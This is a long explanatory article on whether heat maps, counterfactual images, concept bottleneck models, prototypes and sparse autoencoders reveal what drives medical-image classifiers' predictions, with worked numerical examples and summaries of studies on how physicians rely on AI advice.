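Adversarial training removes features that a small change can reverse, whether or not they are signs of disease. Suppose a lesion is 10 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it, and two hospitals' markers differ by 200 levels. If each pixel can change by at most 4 levels, the worst change darkens the lesion by 4 and lightens its surroundings by 4, which leaves 2 of the 10 levels of contrast. Changes of that size leave at least 192 of the 200 levels between the markers, so adversarial training pushes the model away from the lesion and toward the marker.

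*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found this effect in photographs. Across twenty adversarially trained models and five benchmarks, the robust models relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did. The paper's theory predicts that when training limits how much each pixel can change, the effect occurs only if the misleading feature is larger in scale than the real one, as in the marker example. Under some limits on the total change to the image, the effect doesn't require that difference in scale.

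A cleaner map may at least expose such a shortcut. A bright spot over the marker in the corner of an X-ray would alert a radiologist that the model is relying on the marker, which static over the whole image would not reveal. The map helps less when the shortcut lies where the disease would be. For example, a model might detect a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it, and a radiologist could mistake a bright spot over the tube for one over the disease.

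Robust training also protects less against a change of hospital than Mouton and colleagues' results on corrupted scans might suggest. Blur and noise usually leave a hospital's marker legible, so a model that relies on it can still score well on those scans. At a new hospital, the marker may no longer correlate with the disease, and *Explicit Tradeoffs* warns that adversarial training can make a model less reliable under that kind of shift.

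## Can altered versions of the scan show what drives the prediction?

Even a clean heat map only marks a place on the scan, and the physician still has to guess what the model used there. A counterfactual image is more specific because it is a realistic, altered version of the same scan that changes the model's prediction. If a model classifies a chest X-ray as abnormal, but as normal once software draws the heart a little smaller, heart size probably affects the prediction.

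### The same search as an attack

To find such an image, software can look for the smallest change that produces a different prediction:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'$$

Here *x* is the original scan, *x′* the altered one, *d* the distance between them, *f* the model's prediction and *y′* the other diagnosis. The formula allows changes that mean nothing to a physician. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that adversarial perturbations solve the same problem, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) calls such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

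In the 2,500-pixel example, one model combines the visible sign with the grain. For a typical patient with the disease, the sign supplies 2.2 units of evidence, in log-odds, and the grain supplies 8. If *d* is the largest change to any pixel, the smallest change that removes all 10.2 units shifts every pixel by about 0.05, a twentieth of the noise. The altered scan solves the problem but looks the same as the original.

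One remedy is to train the model adversarially. *Clarity* (2022) cites studies in which this greatly improved counterfactual images, which fits with the fact that robust models have readable gradients. To explain an ordinary model, researchers usually restrict the search for counterfactual images.

### What a generator leaves out

A generator is a network trained to produce realistic images. In many designs it draws each image from a list of numbers, *z*, and the software searches over those numbers instead of over pixels:

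$$\min_{z}\; d(x,G(z))\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(z))=y'$$

The altered scan must now be an image that the generator *G* can produce. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) notes that imperceptible adversarial changes can push an image outside the range of real data, and a good generator prevents that.

Suppose a generator can draw the visible sign in either state but leaves out the grain, because the grain's 2,500 faint, independent values don't fit into a short list. The table shows the evidence the model receives from each image.

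| Image | Sign | Grain | Total | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 2.2 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 99.996% |
| Redrawn by the generator | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Redrawn with the sign reversed | −2.2 | 0 | −2.2 | 10% |

A physician who compares the last two images sees the sign change and the probability fall from 90% to 10%. The sign does affect the prediction, but most of the evidence had already disappeared when the generator redrew the scan. If software reversed the sign in the original scan and left the grain alone, 5.8 units of evidence would remain and the model would still give a probability of 99.7%.

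A generator that can draw the grain creates a different problem, because it could reverse the sign and also shift each pixel of grain by 0.03. The shift would remove another 6 units and tip the prediction to "healthy", but the physician would see only the sign change and credit it with the whole effect. Requiring the altered scan to look realistic doesn't prevent this, because the shifted grain is still within the range of real scans. Some attacks use generators for this purpose, according to *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021).

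### Redrawing a chest X-ray

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, used an autoencoder, which has an encoder *E* that compresses an X-ray into a list of numbers and a decoder *D* that redraws it. Their method works out how each number affects the classifier's prediction and moves all the numbers in that direction:

$$z_\lambda = z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

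A positive λ should raise the prediction and a negative one should lower it. The software draws the X-ray at several values of λ and joins the images into a short animation. For example, a heart might shrink as the predicted probability of an enlarged heart falls. Cohen and colleagues call their aim "the exact opposite of an adversarial attack" because the decoder is meant to stop stray pixels from changing.

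The clarity of the animation depended on the length of the autoencoder's list of numbers. With a long list, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. With a shorter one, the heart visibly changed size, but with a very short one, small structures such as ribs disappeared. The researchers settled on 4,608 numbers, about one for every 11 pixels, after tuning the autoencoder to represent the diseases they were studying. They compared the lengths on the same classifier, so the clarity came partly from the autoencoder.

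They also measured how predictions change when the autoencoder redraws an X-ray with no deliberate alteration. On average, predictions fell by 0.12 for patients with the disease and 0.04 for those without it. The table uses their averages to show the gap between the two groups' scores before and after redrawing.

| Classifier | Finding | Gap on original X-rays | Gap on redrawn X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
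| XRV-all | Enlarged heart | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| XRV-all | Fluid around the lung | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| JF Healthcare | Enlarged heart | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| JF Healthcare | Fluid around the lung | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Redrawing the images with an autoencoder removed about a fifth of the gap for the first classifier and about 70% for the second. The lost details are not necessarily fragile features, because an autoencoder can also blur a sharp edge that a radiologist would recognise. Either way, an animation made from the redrawn images cannot show how the classifier used those details.

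Two radiologists then judged 240 positive predictions by XRV-all, half of which were wrong. They saw each case once with three kinds of gradient map and once with the animation and a map made from it. On a five-point scale, the animation raised their confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 (p = 0.01) and in wrong ones by 0.04 (p = 0.57). The first increase is small compared with its standard deviation of 0.95, and Cohen and colleagues had expected confidence in wrong predictions to fall. But the radiologists found the animations more intuitive, and one of them concluded that the model sometimes predicted a collapsed lung just because the patient had a chest tube.

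### From a skin image to a dermatologist's description

A more systematic audit comes from DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint of May 2023. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* later published the work as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The researchers, some of whom had earlier found shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers, examined five programs that tell melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two were smartphone apps. They trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections, with the loss

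$$L = L_{\text{real}} + 3\,L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{pred}} .$$

The first term penalises images that a second network can tell from real ones. The second penalises the generator if it cannot recover the original from the altered version, which discourages needless changes. The third penalises it if the classifier's output misses a chosen target. The audit then went as follows:

1. The generator draws a "benign" and a "malignant" version of an image.
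2. The researchers keep the pair only if the classifier puts the two versions on opposite sides of its cut-off and two dermatologists see no serious artefacts.
3. The dermatologists separately judge which version looks more like melanoma, without knowing which is which.
4. They describe every difference they notice and record which version shows more of it.
5. The researchers merge similar descriptions, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", and count how often each difference occurs.

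For each classifier, the dermatologists assessed 92 ordinary clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying skin scope. This came to 960 pairs across all the classifiers. At roughly 30 minutes for every 20 pairs, each dermatologist would have needed about 24 hours.

Darker lesion pigmentation was the most frequent difference for every classifier. It usually made a malignant prediction more likely, as it would for a dermatologist, except when ModelDerm was given dermoscopic images, a type it had never been trained on. The classifiers also responded to features that no established melanoma guideline uses, such as brown spots, hair and a pink tint on the surrounding skin. For one classifier, the tint differed in 42% of dermoscopic pairs. The app Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers were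 more accurate, so agreement with experts did not reliably indicate accuracy.

The audit is good evidence that these visible attributes matter, but it could easily miss fragile features. DeGrave and colleagues reduced the weight on the second term from 100 to 3 because they wanted changes that people could see. Step 2 also discards any image whose prediction the generator cannot reverse, and invisible features may dominate in those images. The counts measure how often dermatologists noticed a difference, not how far it changed the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have kept them from finding patterns peculiar to AI.

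### Changing one attribute at a time

When two images differ in several ways, it is hard to tell which difference changed the prediction. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, worked with a generator called StylEx, whose internal numbers tend to control separate attributes. They trained it to preserve the classifier's output when it redraws an image, which addresses the loss seen with the autoencoder. They then used software to raise and lower one number at a time and find those that often changed the prediction by more than 0.15, and showed the results to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists.

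Lang and colleagues applied this to eight tasks on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and photographs of the outer eye. Some attributes were known signs, such as an enlarged left ventricle for an abnormal X-ray and spoke-like opacities for a cataract. Others looked like shortcuts. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, probably because both are more common in women. The exposure of an X-ray affected whether the model classified it as abnormal, perhaps because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients. The direction of this effect is unclear because the summary links abnormality to underexposure but the results link it to overexposure.

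The panel's experts could not clearly describe or explain some of the attributes, even though the animation made the change visible. A generator can therefore make a feature easier to see without making it meaningful. Lang and colleagues present their method as a way to generate hypotheses about models and datasets, and do not recommend it for explaining a single patient's prediction in the clinic.

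### Better generators, or none

Newer work often uses diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps, or a related technique called flow matching. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used flow matching to adapt large pretrained image models to show how a patient's X-ray would have looked under different circumstances. They tested the result, RadCF, on three chest X-ray datasets and report that its images helped to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. A generator that changes a chosen attribute without using the classifier is less likely to exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

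In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that using any generator means explaining one black box with another, and their method doesn't use one. It starts with training images that the classifier labels diseased. For each image, it finds a small set of pixels that is enough to keep that prediction when it masks the rest. To alter a scan that the classifier labels healthy, it finds the most similar diseased image and marks a rectangle at the matching place in the scan. It then moves the brightness values inside the rectangle toward those of the important pixels until the prediction changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

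Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin images. The better of two versions changed the prediction for 85% of the slices and 67% of the skin images while staying within a fairly strict limit on visible difference. An older type of generator and a diffusion model usually made much larger changes. The older generator's outputs were also far more similar to one another than the original scans were, which suggests that it had learned one alteration that worked on almost every image.

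However, the comparison favours methods that make small changes, and a standard adversarial perturbation would probably do better still. The new method also copies brightness values without their arrangement, so it cannot show that a particular texture matters. Kelly and colleagues reply that an audit doesn't require clinical realism, and that if a meaningless alteration makes the model predict "disease", it exposes a fault in the model. This defence is fair for a developer's audit, but a physician would still not know which sign to look for in the scan. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

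### Testing the visible change

Running the altered image through a separately trained model can expose a quirk of the original model, much as in the test by Crawford and colleagues. But the two models may also disagree because they use different signs, and their agreement is weak evidence if they share a shortcut or a fragile feature. An adversarially trained model provides a stricter test. In the 2,500-pixel example, it would respond to the reversed sign but not to the shifted grain.

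A second model cannot separate attributes that changed together. In the skin audit, the malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or lighting. They had a better test for the pink tint. They shifted the colour of 20,260 real images using a formula rather than a generator, and each classifier's predictions moved in the direction the audit had suggested. The largest average change was 0.17, for DeepDerm. Most attributes cannot be tested this way because software cannot yet reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

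Such an edit, where possible, also shows how much of the prediction the visible change accounts for. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a 95% probability of being abnormal, and shrinking the heart in the original image lowers this to 90%. The log-odds fall from 2.94 to 2.20, about a quarter of the way to an even chance (a log-odds of 0). If the model gives a generated image with the same smaller heart a probability of 30%, most of that fall came from something else that the generator changed or left out.

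## Can a model be made to reason from findings a physician can see?

Heat maps and altered scans explain a prediction after the model has made it. A developer can instead build the explanation into the model, so that its diagnosis depends on named findings, such as a narrowed joint, or on comparisons with stored cases.

### Diagnosis through named findings

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part, *g*, turns the scan into a short list of finding scores. The other, *f*, computes the diagnosis from those scores and never receives the scan itself:

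$$\hat{y}=f(g(x))$$

Take an invented model for severe knee arthritis that scores two findings between 0 and 1:

$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + 3\times\text{narrowing} + 1.5\times\text{bone spurs}$$

If an X-ray scores 0.9 for narrowing of the joint space and 0.2 for bone spurs, the log-odds are 1.0 and the probability of severe arthritis is 73%. A physician who looks at the X-ray may decide that the joint only seems narrow because of the angle of the knee. If the physician changes the narrowing score to 0.1, the log-odds fall to −1.4 and the probability falls to 20%.

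*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had scored ten findings on each, along with the overall severity on a scale from 0 to 3. An ordinary network's typical error on that scale was 0.441. The bottleneck models' error was 0.435 when *f* learned from the radiologists' finding scores and 0.418 when it learned from the scores that *g* predicted. Replacing two of the ten predicted scores with the radiologists' scores reduced the error to about 0.3.

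The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here, but knee arthritis is a favourable case because radiologists grade it by these same findings. On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck models misidentified 20% to 24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

A developer can also measure how much each finding matters by withholding it. When *Knee-xRAI* (2026) withheld joint narrowing from another knee model, the share of the most severe cases that the model recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of the next grade down fell from 76% to 19%. The model's bone spur scores were much less dependable. Their agreement with human graders averaged 0.38 across four sites on the knee, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A physician using such a model should check the narrowing first.

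### Extra information in a finding score

The diagnosis depends only on the finding scores, but a score can carry information unrelated to the finding, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two knees are equally narrowed and have no spurs, but the model scores the narrowing at 0.95 in one and 0.70 in the other because the X-rays come from different hospitals. The invented formula gives probabilities of 70% and 52%. A physician would agree that both joints are narrow and would have no reason to correct either score, even though the difference in probability is due entirely to the hospital.

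Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how much extra information can leak through a model's scores for findings. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and had a network score each remaining digit for two findings, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither finding was true of any remaining digit, so the true findings could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores distinguished them with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores reflected how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which happened to differ between odd and even digits.

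The first network had learned its scores without any information about odd and even. Leakage can be worse when the two networks are trained together, because the first can then adjust its scores to improve the second's predictions. In an artificial task whose answer depended on three findings, Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model only two of them. Its AUC was 0.999, while a network that received the true values of those two findings reached 0.875.

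One measure of leakage is the extra information that a predicted finding ĉ carries about the diagnosis *y*, compared with the true finding *c*:

$$I(\hat{c};\,y)-I(c;\,y)$$

*I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed mutual information for four designs. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and the leakiest design scored 0.108. ECBM scored 0.002, but it predicts the diagnosis from the image rather than from its findings. A low leakage score is therefore useful to a physician only if the findings determine the model's diagnosis.

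A simple remedy is to round every score to yes or no. Both knees in the example would then have a narrowing score of 1 and a probability of 73%. But rounding also discards the difference between mild and severe narrowing, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no answers can leak information if there are enough of them.

Leakage is hard to notice because a model's findings can be accurate and still leak, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). Correcting the findings may expose it. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), corrections can make a leaky model less accurate because they remove the hidden information from its scores. Koh and colleagues saw this in a jointly trained model that gave the findings little weight. Its error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted findings with the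 true ones. Before using a model, a hospital could run the same test by entering its radiologists' findings for a few hundred past scans. If the diagnoses do not improve, the scores probably measure something other than the findings they are named after.

Developers are tempted to allow leakage because a list of findings is rarely complete. Some designs add a bypass, a direct path from the image to the diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts this as a route for leakage but notes that removing it can substantially reduce performance. With a bypass, a physician who corrects a finding cannot know how much of the diagnosis still depends on information taken directly from the image.

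### Visible findings, invisible evidence

The part of the model that detects findings is an ordinary neural network, so it may recognise a narrowed joint from patterns that no physician can see. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that such detectors can depend on parts of the image outside the finding, even if the training data contain no shortcut that would reward this.

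In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked knee models of the kind Koh and colleagues built. They computed small perturbations that changed the finding scores without changing the severity grade, and counted an attack as successful if a score moved by more than 2 points. The attacks succeeded on 62% of the findings when the two parts of the model were trained together and 54% when they were trained one after the other. Adversarial training on the finding scores cut the success rate to between 1% and 5%. As with other attacks, success doesn't prove that the models relied on useful nonrobust features.

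Fragile evidence does less harm here than in a direct diagnosis. The joint space is visible on the X-ray, so a physician can check whether it is narrow and cite the narrowing as a reason without knowing how the model detected it. This works only for findings that the physician can judge independently. If the finding is a faint haze on which radiologists often disagree, the physician may simply accept the model's score, and the decision again rests on evidence that nobody can check.

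### Does medical knowledge help after a distribution shift?

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built a bottleneck model, KnoBo, from the medical literature. They used a language model to generate 150 questions for each type of image from articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. One question, for example, is whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity. For X-rays, they used another language model to extract answers from the written reports for 377,110 images, then trained one detector per question on these answers. KnoBo multiplies each detector's output by a weight and adds up the results. Training penalises a weight whose sign contradicts medical knowledge, such as one that counts an indicator of infection as evidence against it.

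The researchers tested it on ten deliberately misleading tasks, five with X-rays and five with skin images. In one, the training images with disease came from one hospital collection and those without it from another, and the test images reversed this pairing. The others used features such as age, sex or skin colour instead. Each of the ten tasks had two equally common answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives average accuracy on these tasks and on ten ordinary ones.

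| Model | X-ray, trap as in training | X-ray, trap reversed | X-ray, ordinary tasks | Skin, trap as in training | Skin, trap reversed | Skin, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Transformer first trained on the findings, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| Same findings plus a bypass | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
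| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo performed best on the reversed traps. Compared with the vision transformer, it scored about six points lower on ordinary skin images and no lower on ordinary X-rays. The bypass removed most of the protection against the traps. But on X-rays, a network without a bottleneck did nearly as well on the reversed traps after learning from the same findings, so much of the benefit there came from the extra training data. KnoBo's score of 58.8% is also not much better than guessing, and it scored only 38.8% when the trap was the patient's age.

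A physician cannot always confirm a textbook finding on a given scan. Two medical students rated a sample of KnoBo's X-ray questions 3.70 out of 4 for relevance to diagnosis, but 2.77 for whether someone could verify the answer from the image.

### From disease to finding

The newest chest X-ray model of this type reverses the usual calculation. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, estimate how often each disease produces each finding, then work back from the findings to the disease. The probability of a finding *c* is

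$$P(c=1\mid y)=1-(1-\lambda)\prod_{j\,\in\,\text{diseases present}}(1-\eta_j),$$

where η is the chance that a disease produces the finding and λ covers all other causes.

Suppose pneumonia has a 0.6 chance of producing an opacity, other causes have a 0.1 chance, and 20% of patients have pneumonia. An opacity then appears in 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 64%, of patients with pneumonia and in 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a visible opacity raises the probability of pneumonia from 20% to 62%. If the radiologist decides there is no opacity, the probability falls to 9%.

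A radiologist filled in a table of which findings each disease can cause, and the model, XpertCausal, could use only those links. Its AUC averaged 0.797 across six labels, compared with 0.763 for a version that learned its links from the data. That version also linked a collapsed lung to an unremarkable X-ray, which makes no medical sense. A physician can read the radiologist's whole table, with 11 findings and six labels, and object to any entry.

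These figures probably make the bottleneck look better than it is. An ordinary network of the same type had an AUC of only 0.683, which seems low for chest X-rays, especially as the same design averaged 0.801 at detecting the findings. Rafferty and colleagues also extracted the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports by searching for phrases. Some entries on the list of findings, such as "infection", are closer to a diagnosis than to something a radiologist sees. The researchers have yet to ask radiologists whether the explanations are useful.

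### Comparison with stored cases

A prototype model compares parts of a new scan with parts of past ones. The network divides the scan into patches and describes each by a list of numbers. It does the same for the stored patches, the prototypes, and measures the squared distance *d* between the two lists. The similarity score is

$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. With an ε of 0.0001, a distance of 0.02 gives a score of 3.9, a distance of 1 gives 0.69 and a distance of 9 gives 0.11. The model adds up weighted similarity scores to reach its prediction, and software can display the best-matching patch beside the prototype.

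*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapts this design to breast masses on mammograms. Its prototypes show margins that are spiculated (with spikes radiating outward), indistinct or sharply defined. The model first scores the margin type, then uses those scores to predict whether the mass is malignant. Margins are part of BI-RADS, one of the familiar scoring systems that most senior radiologists in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues favoured.

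Barnett and colleagues first tried an existing prototype model, ProtoPNet, without changes. It was accurate, but the patches it matched often had nothing to do with the margin. They had 1,136 images from 484 patients, too few to expect training alone to correct this. So a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on just 30 images, and the researchers penalised the model during training whenever a prototype matched a patch outside the marks. They report no loss of accuracy in classifying margins compared with an ordinary network trained on the same data, but *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, reports some loss compared with the best ordinary networks on its own tasks.

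A radiologist can check whether the highlighted patch lies on the margin and whether the margin has spikes like those in the prototype. But the similarity score comes from the network's internal numbers, and two patches with similar numbers may not look alike to a person.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that small changes to an image can corrupt the explanations of ProtoPNets that identify birds. In one image, a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head. After a perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel, the same prototype matched the bird's stomach even more strongly. The model still named the correct species, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the faulty explanation.

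In their other experiment, which needed no attacker, they compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. When they showed the model a test image of one of these species in its original quality, its similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply, although the compressed and original versions looked much the same to a person. The model had learned to use traces of compression, and the display of matching patches did not reveal this. If one hospital compressed its images and also treated most of the cancers, a patch could match one from a past cancer mainly because both images had been compressed by the same software.

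Hoffmann and colleagues found that adversarial training and more varied training images made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy. They warn that such flaws would be harder to spot in medical images than in pictures of birds, but they did not test any scans.

### Comparing the left and right breast

Radiologists routinely compare a patient's two breasts because a difference between them can indicate cancer. AsymMirai uses this comparison to predict breast cancer risk. It is a modified version of Mirai, a black-box risk model. It keeps the layers that turn mammograms into features and replaces the rest with a measure of asymmetry.

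*VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model that borrows the idea, sets out the calculation. The software mirrors the feature map of one breast so that it lines up with the other, then subtracts one from the other. At each location *h*, *w*, the difference is

$$D_{h,w}=\sqrt{\sum_c (L_{c,h,w}-R_{c,h,w})^2},$$

where *L* and *R* are the two breasts' values for feature *c*. If a location has the values (4, 1) on the left and (1, 5) on the right, the difference is √(9 + 16), or 5. The location with the largest difference is the one the physician should look at.

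Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) developed AsymMirai, a simpler model than Mirai. They reported an AUC of 0.79 for predicting cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71 for Mirai. The two models' risk scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so each set of scores accounts for only about half the variance in the other. AsymMirai is a fairly good model in its own right, but not a full explanation of Mirai.

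A physician can compare the two marked areas and judge whether they differ. The features still come from Mirai, so a large difference might reflect either a visible dense area or a texture that no one can see. The comparison should at least cancel traces of the scanner, because the same machine usually images both breasts on the same day, but it would not cancel differences in how the technician positioned each breast.

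### Naming features after training

Many models already in use have no named findings or prototypes. Researchers can still search a finished network for features that correspond to findings.

Researchers who know which finding to look for can use a concept vector. They collect the network's internal numbers for scans with and without the finding and fit a straight boundary between the two groups. The concept vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the scans with the finding. The researchers measure how the diagnosis score changes along it. If the vector for narrowing is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the score is (2, −1), the score rises at a rate of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1, or 0.4, per unit moved along the vector.

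An ordinary network may not represent the finding clearly enough for this to work. Koh and colleagues used such linear methods to look for the ten findings in their standard knee network. The average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. They add that even an accurate vector does not let a researcher change one finding without changing anything else in the network. The method does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the original model unchanged, but a physician cannot use it to correct a diagnosis.

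Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used to study superposition, don't require a list of findings in advance. They approximate a layer's output *a* as a sum of learned directions *v*:

$$a\approx b+\sum_j f_j v_j$$

Here *b* is a constant, and on any one image most of the strengths *f* are zero. Someone then has to name each direction, usually after looking at the images in which it is strongest.

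*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) found directions in a chest X-ray model that correspond to bowel obstruction, orthopaedic rods and screws, deep brain stimulators, piercings and inverted brightness. One direction responded to X-rays of women with no detected disease, which mixes a fact about the patient with a medical finding. Such a list could help a developer find shortcuts, such as a diagnosis of pneumonia that depends on piercings.

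However, the images that activate a direction most strongly are weak evidence for its name. A direction that responds most strongly to bowel obstruction may also respond faintly to something else in thousands of other X-rays. In pathology, researchers can check a name against a separate measurement. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that some directions closely tracked the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes in the tissue. In mammography, *Mammo-SAE* (2025) compared directions for masses and calcifications with the marked locations of those findings, and they often matched. It also found that confounding factors influenced the model.

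*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest figures on how much of a model its named parts cover. A language model named the directions that the autoencoders found. The autoencoders reproduced up to 94.1% of the variance in the features of medical foundation models, and ten directions alone recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance on diagnostic and other tasks.

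Both figures could be high even if the original model relies heavily on fragile features. The faint shift in the 2,500-pixel example makes up so little of each pixel's variance that an autoencoder could lose it and still reproduce nearly all of the variance. A model that used only the visible sign would be correct about 91% as often as the best model, although the sign typically supplies only a fifth of the best model's evidence. Recovering most of the performance with ten named directions shows that those directions are useful, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on them.

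A more direct test would leave the original classifier unchanged, remove the named directions from its internal numbers and measure how far the prediction falls. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for this kind of controlled experiment, though it uses everyday images. If removing every named direction lowered the log-odds of disease from 10.2 to 8.0, those directions would account for about 22% of the evidence, and the physician would know that most of the prediction was still unexplained.

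## Do explanations help physicians catch wrong predictions?

After reading an explanation, a physician must still decide whether to follow the model's advice. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. An explanation can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other.

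### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

If the model's advice is right in a share *q* of cases, a physician's overall accuracy with the model is

$$A = q\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the last two terms are the physician's accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Suppose physicians working alone diagnose 80% of scans correctly. A hospital tries two explanations for the same model, one that is very persuasive and one that makes errors easier to notice.

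| | Persuasive | Error-revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice is right | 98% | 94% |
| Accuracy when advice is wrong | 30% | 66% |
| Overall, if the model is right in 90% of cases | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Overall, if the model is right in 70% of cases | 77.6% | 85.6% |

If the model were right in 90% of cases, a trial that reported only overall accuracy would find no difference. If a new scanner then lowered the model's accuracy to 70% and the physicians behaved as before, the persuasive explanation would leave them less accurate than they would be with no model.

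Models tend to err on difficult scans, where physicians err too. When physicians who receive wrong advice do poorly, the difficulty of the scans may therefore be the cause. A study can measure the effect of the advice only if other physicians read the same scans with correct advice or none.

### When the explanation exposes the flaw

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a systematically biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Of these, 226 saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician read nine case descriptions and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.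 Six of the cases came with a prediction, according to a US government summary of the study.

Predictions from a standard model, shown with image-based explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. That gain includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so the explanations contributed only part of it. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the loss. With effects of this size, the harm would cancel the benefit if the bias affected about 28% of patients.

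These explanations did show what was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of an explanation that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A heat map that exposes a shortcut isn't enough if the reader doesn't recognise the shortcut or act on it. The participants were not radiologists, who might have found bone density a strange basis for diagnosing lung disease.

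### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

A 2022 experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, separated right advice from wrong advice more clearly. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, usually with right advice on six and wrong advice on two. Half of the experiment used local explanations, boxes drawn around the suspicious regions. The other half used global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's.

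| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The same X-ray could come with correct or incorrect advice, so harder cases do not explain the drop in accuracy. For one collapsed lung, physicians who saw boxes were right 74 times out of 77 when the advice was correct, but only 4 times out of 19 when it suggested pneumonia. Every group received advice, so we cannot tell from this experiment how often physicians would have been right on their own.

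Boxes had a statistically clear advantage when the advice was right, but the small difference when it was wrong could easily be chance. Physicians also agreed with both right and wrong advice more quickly when they saw boxes, which the researchers interpret as physicians relying on the advice without checking it.

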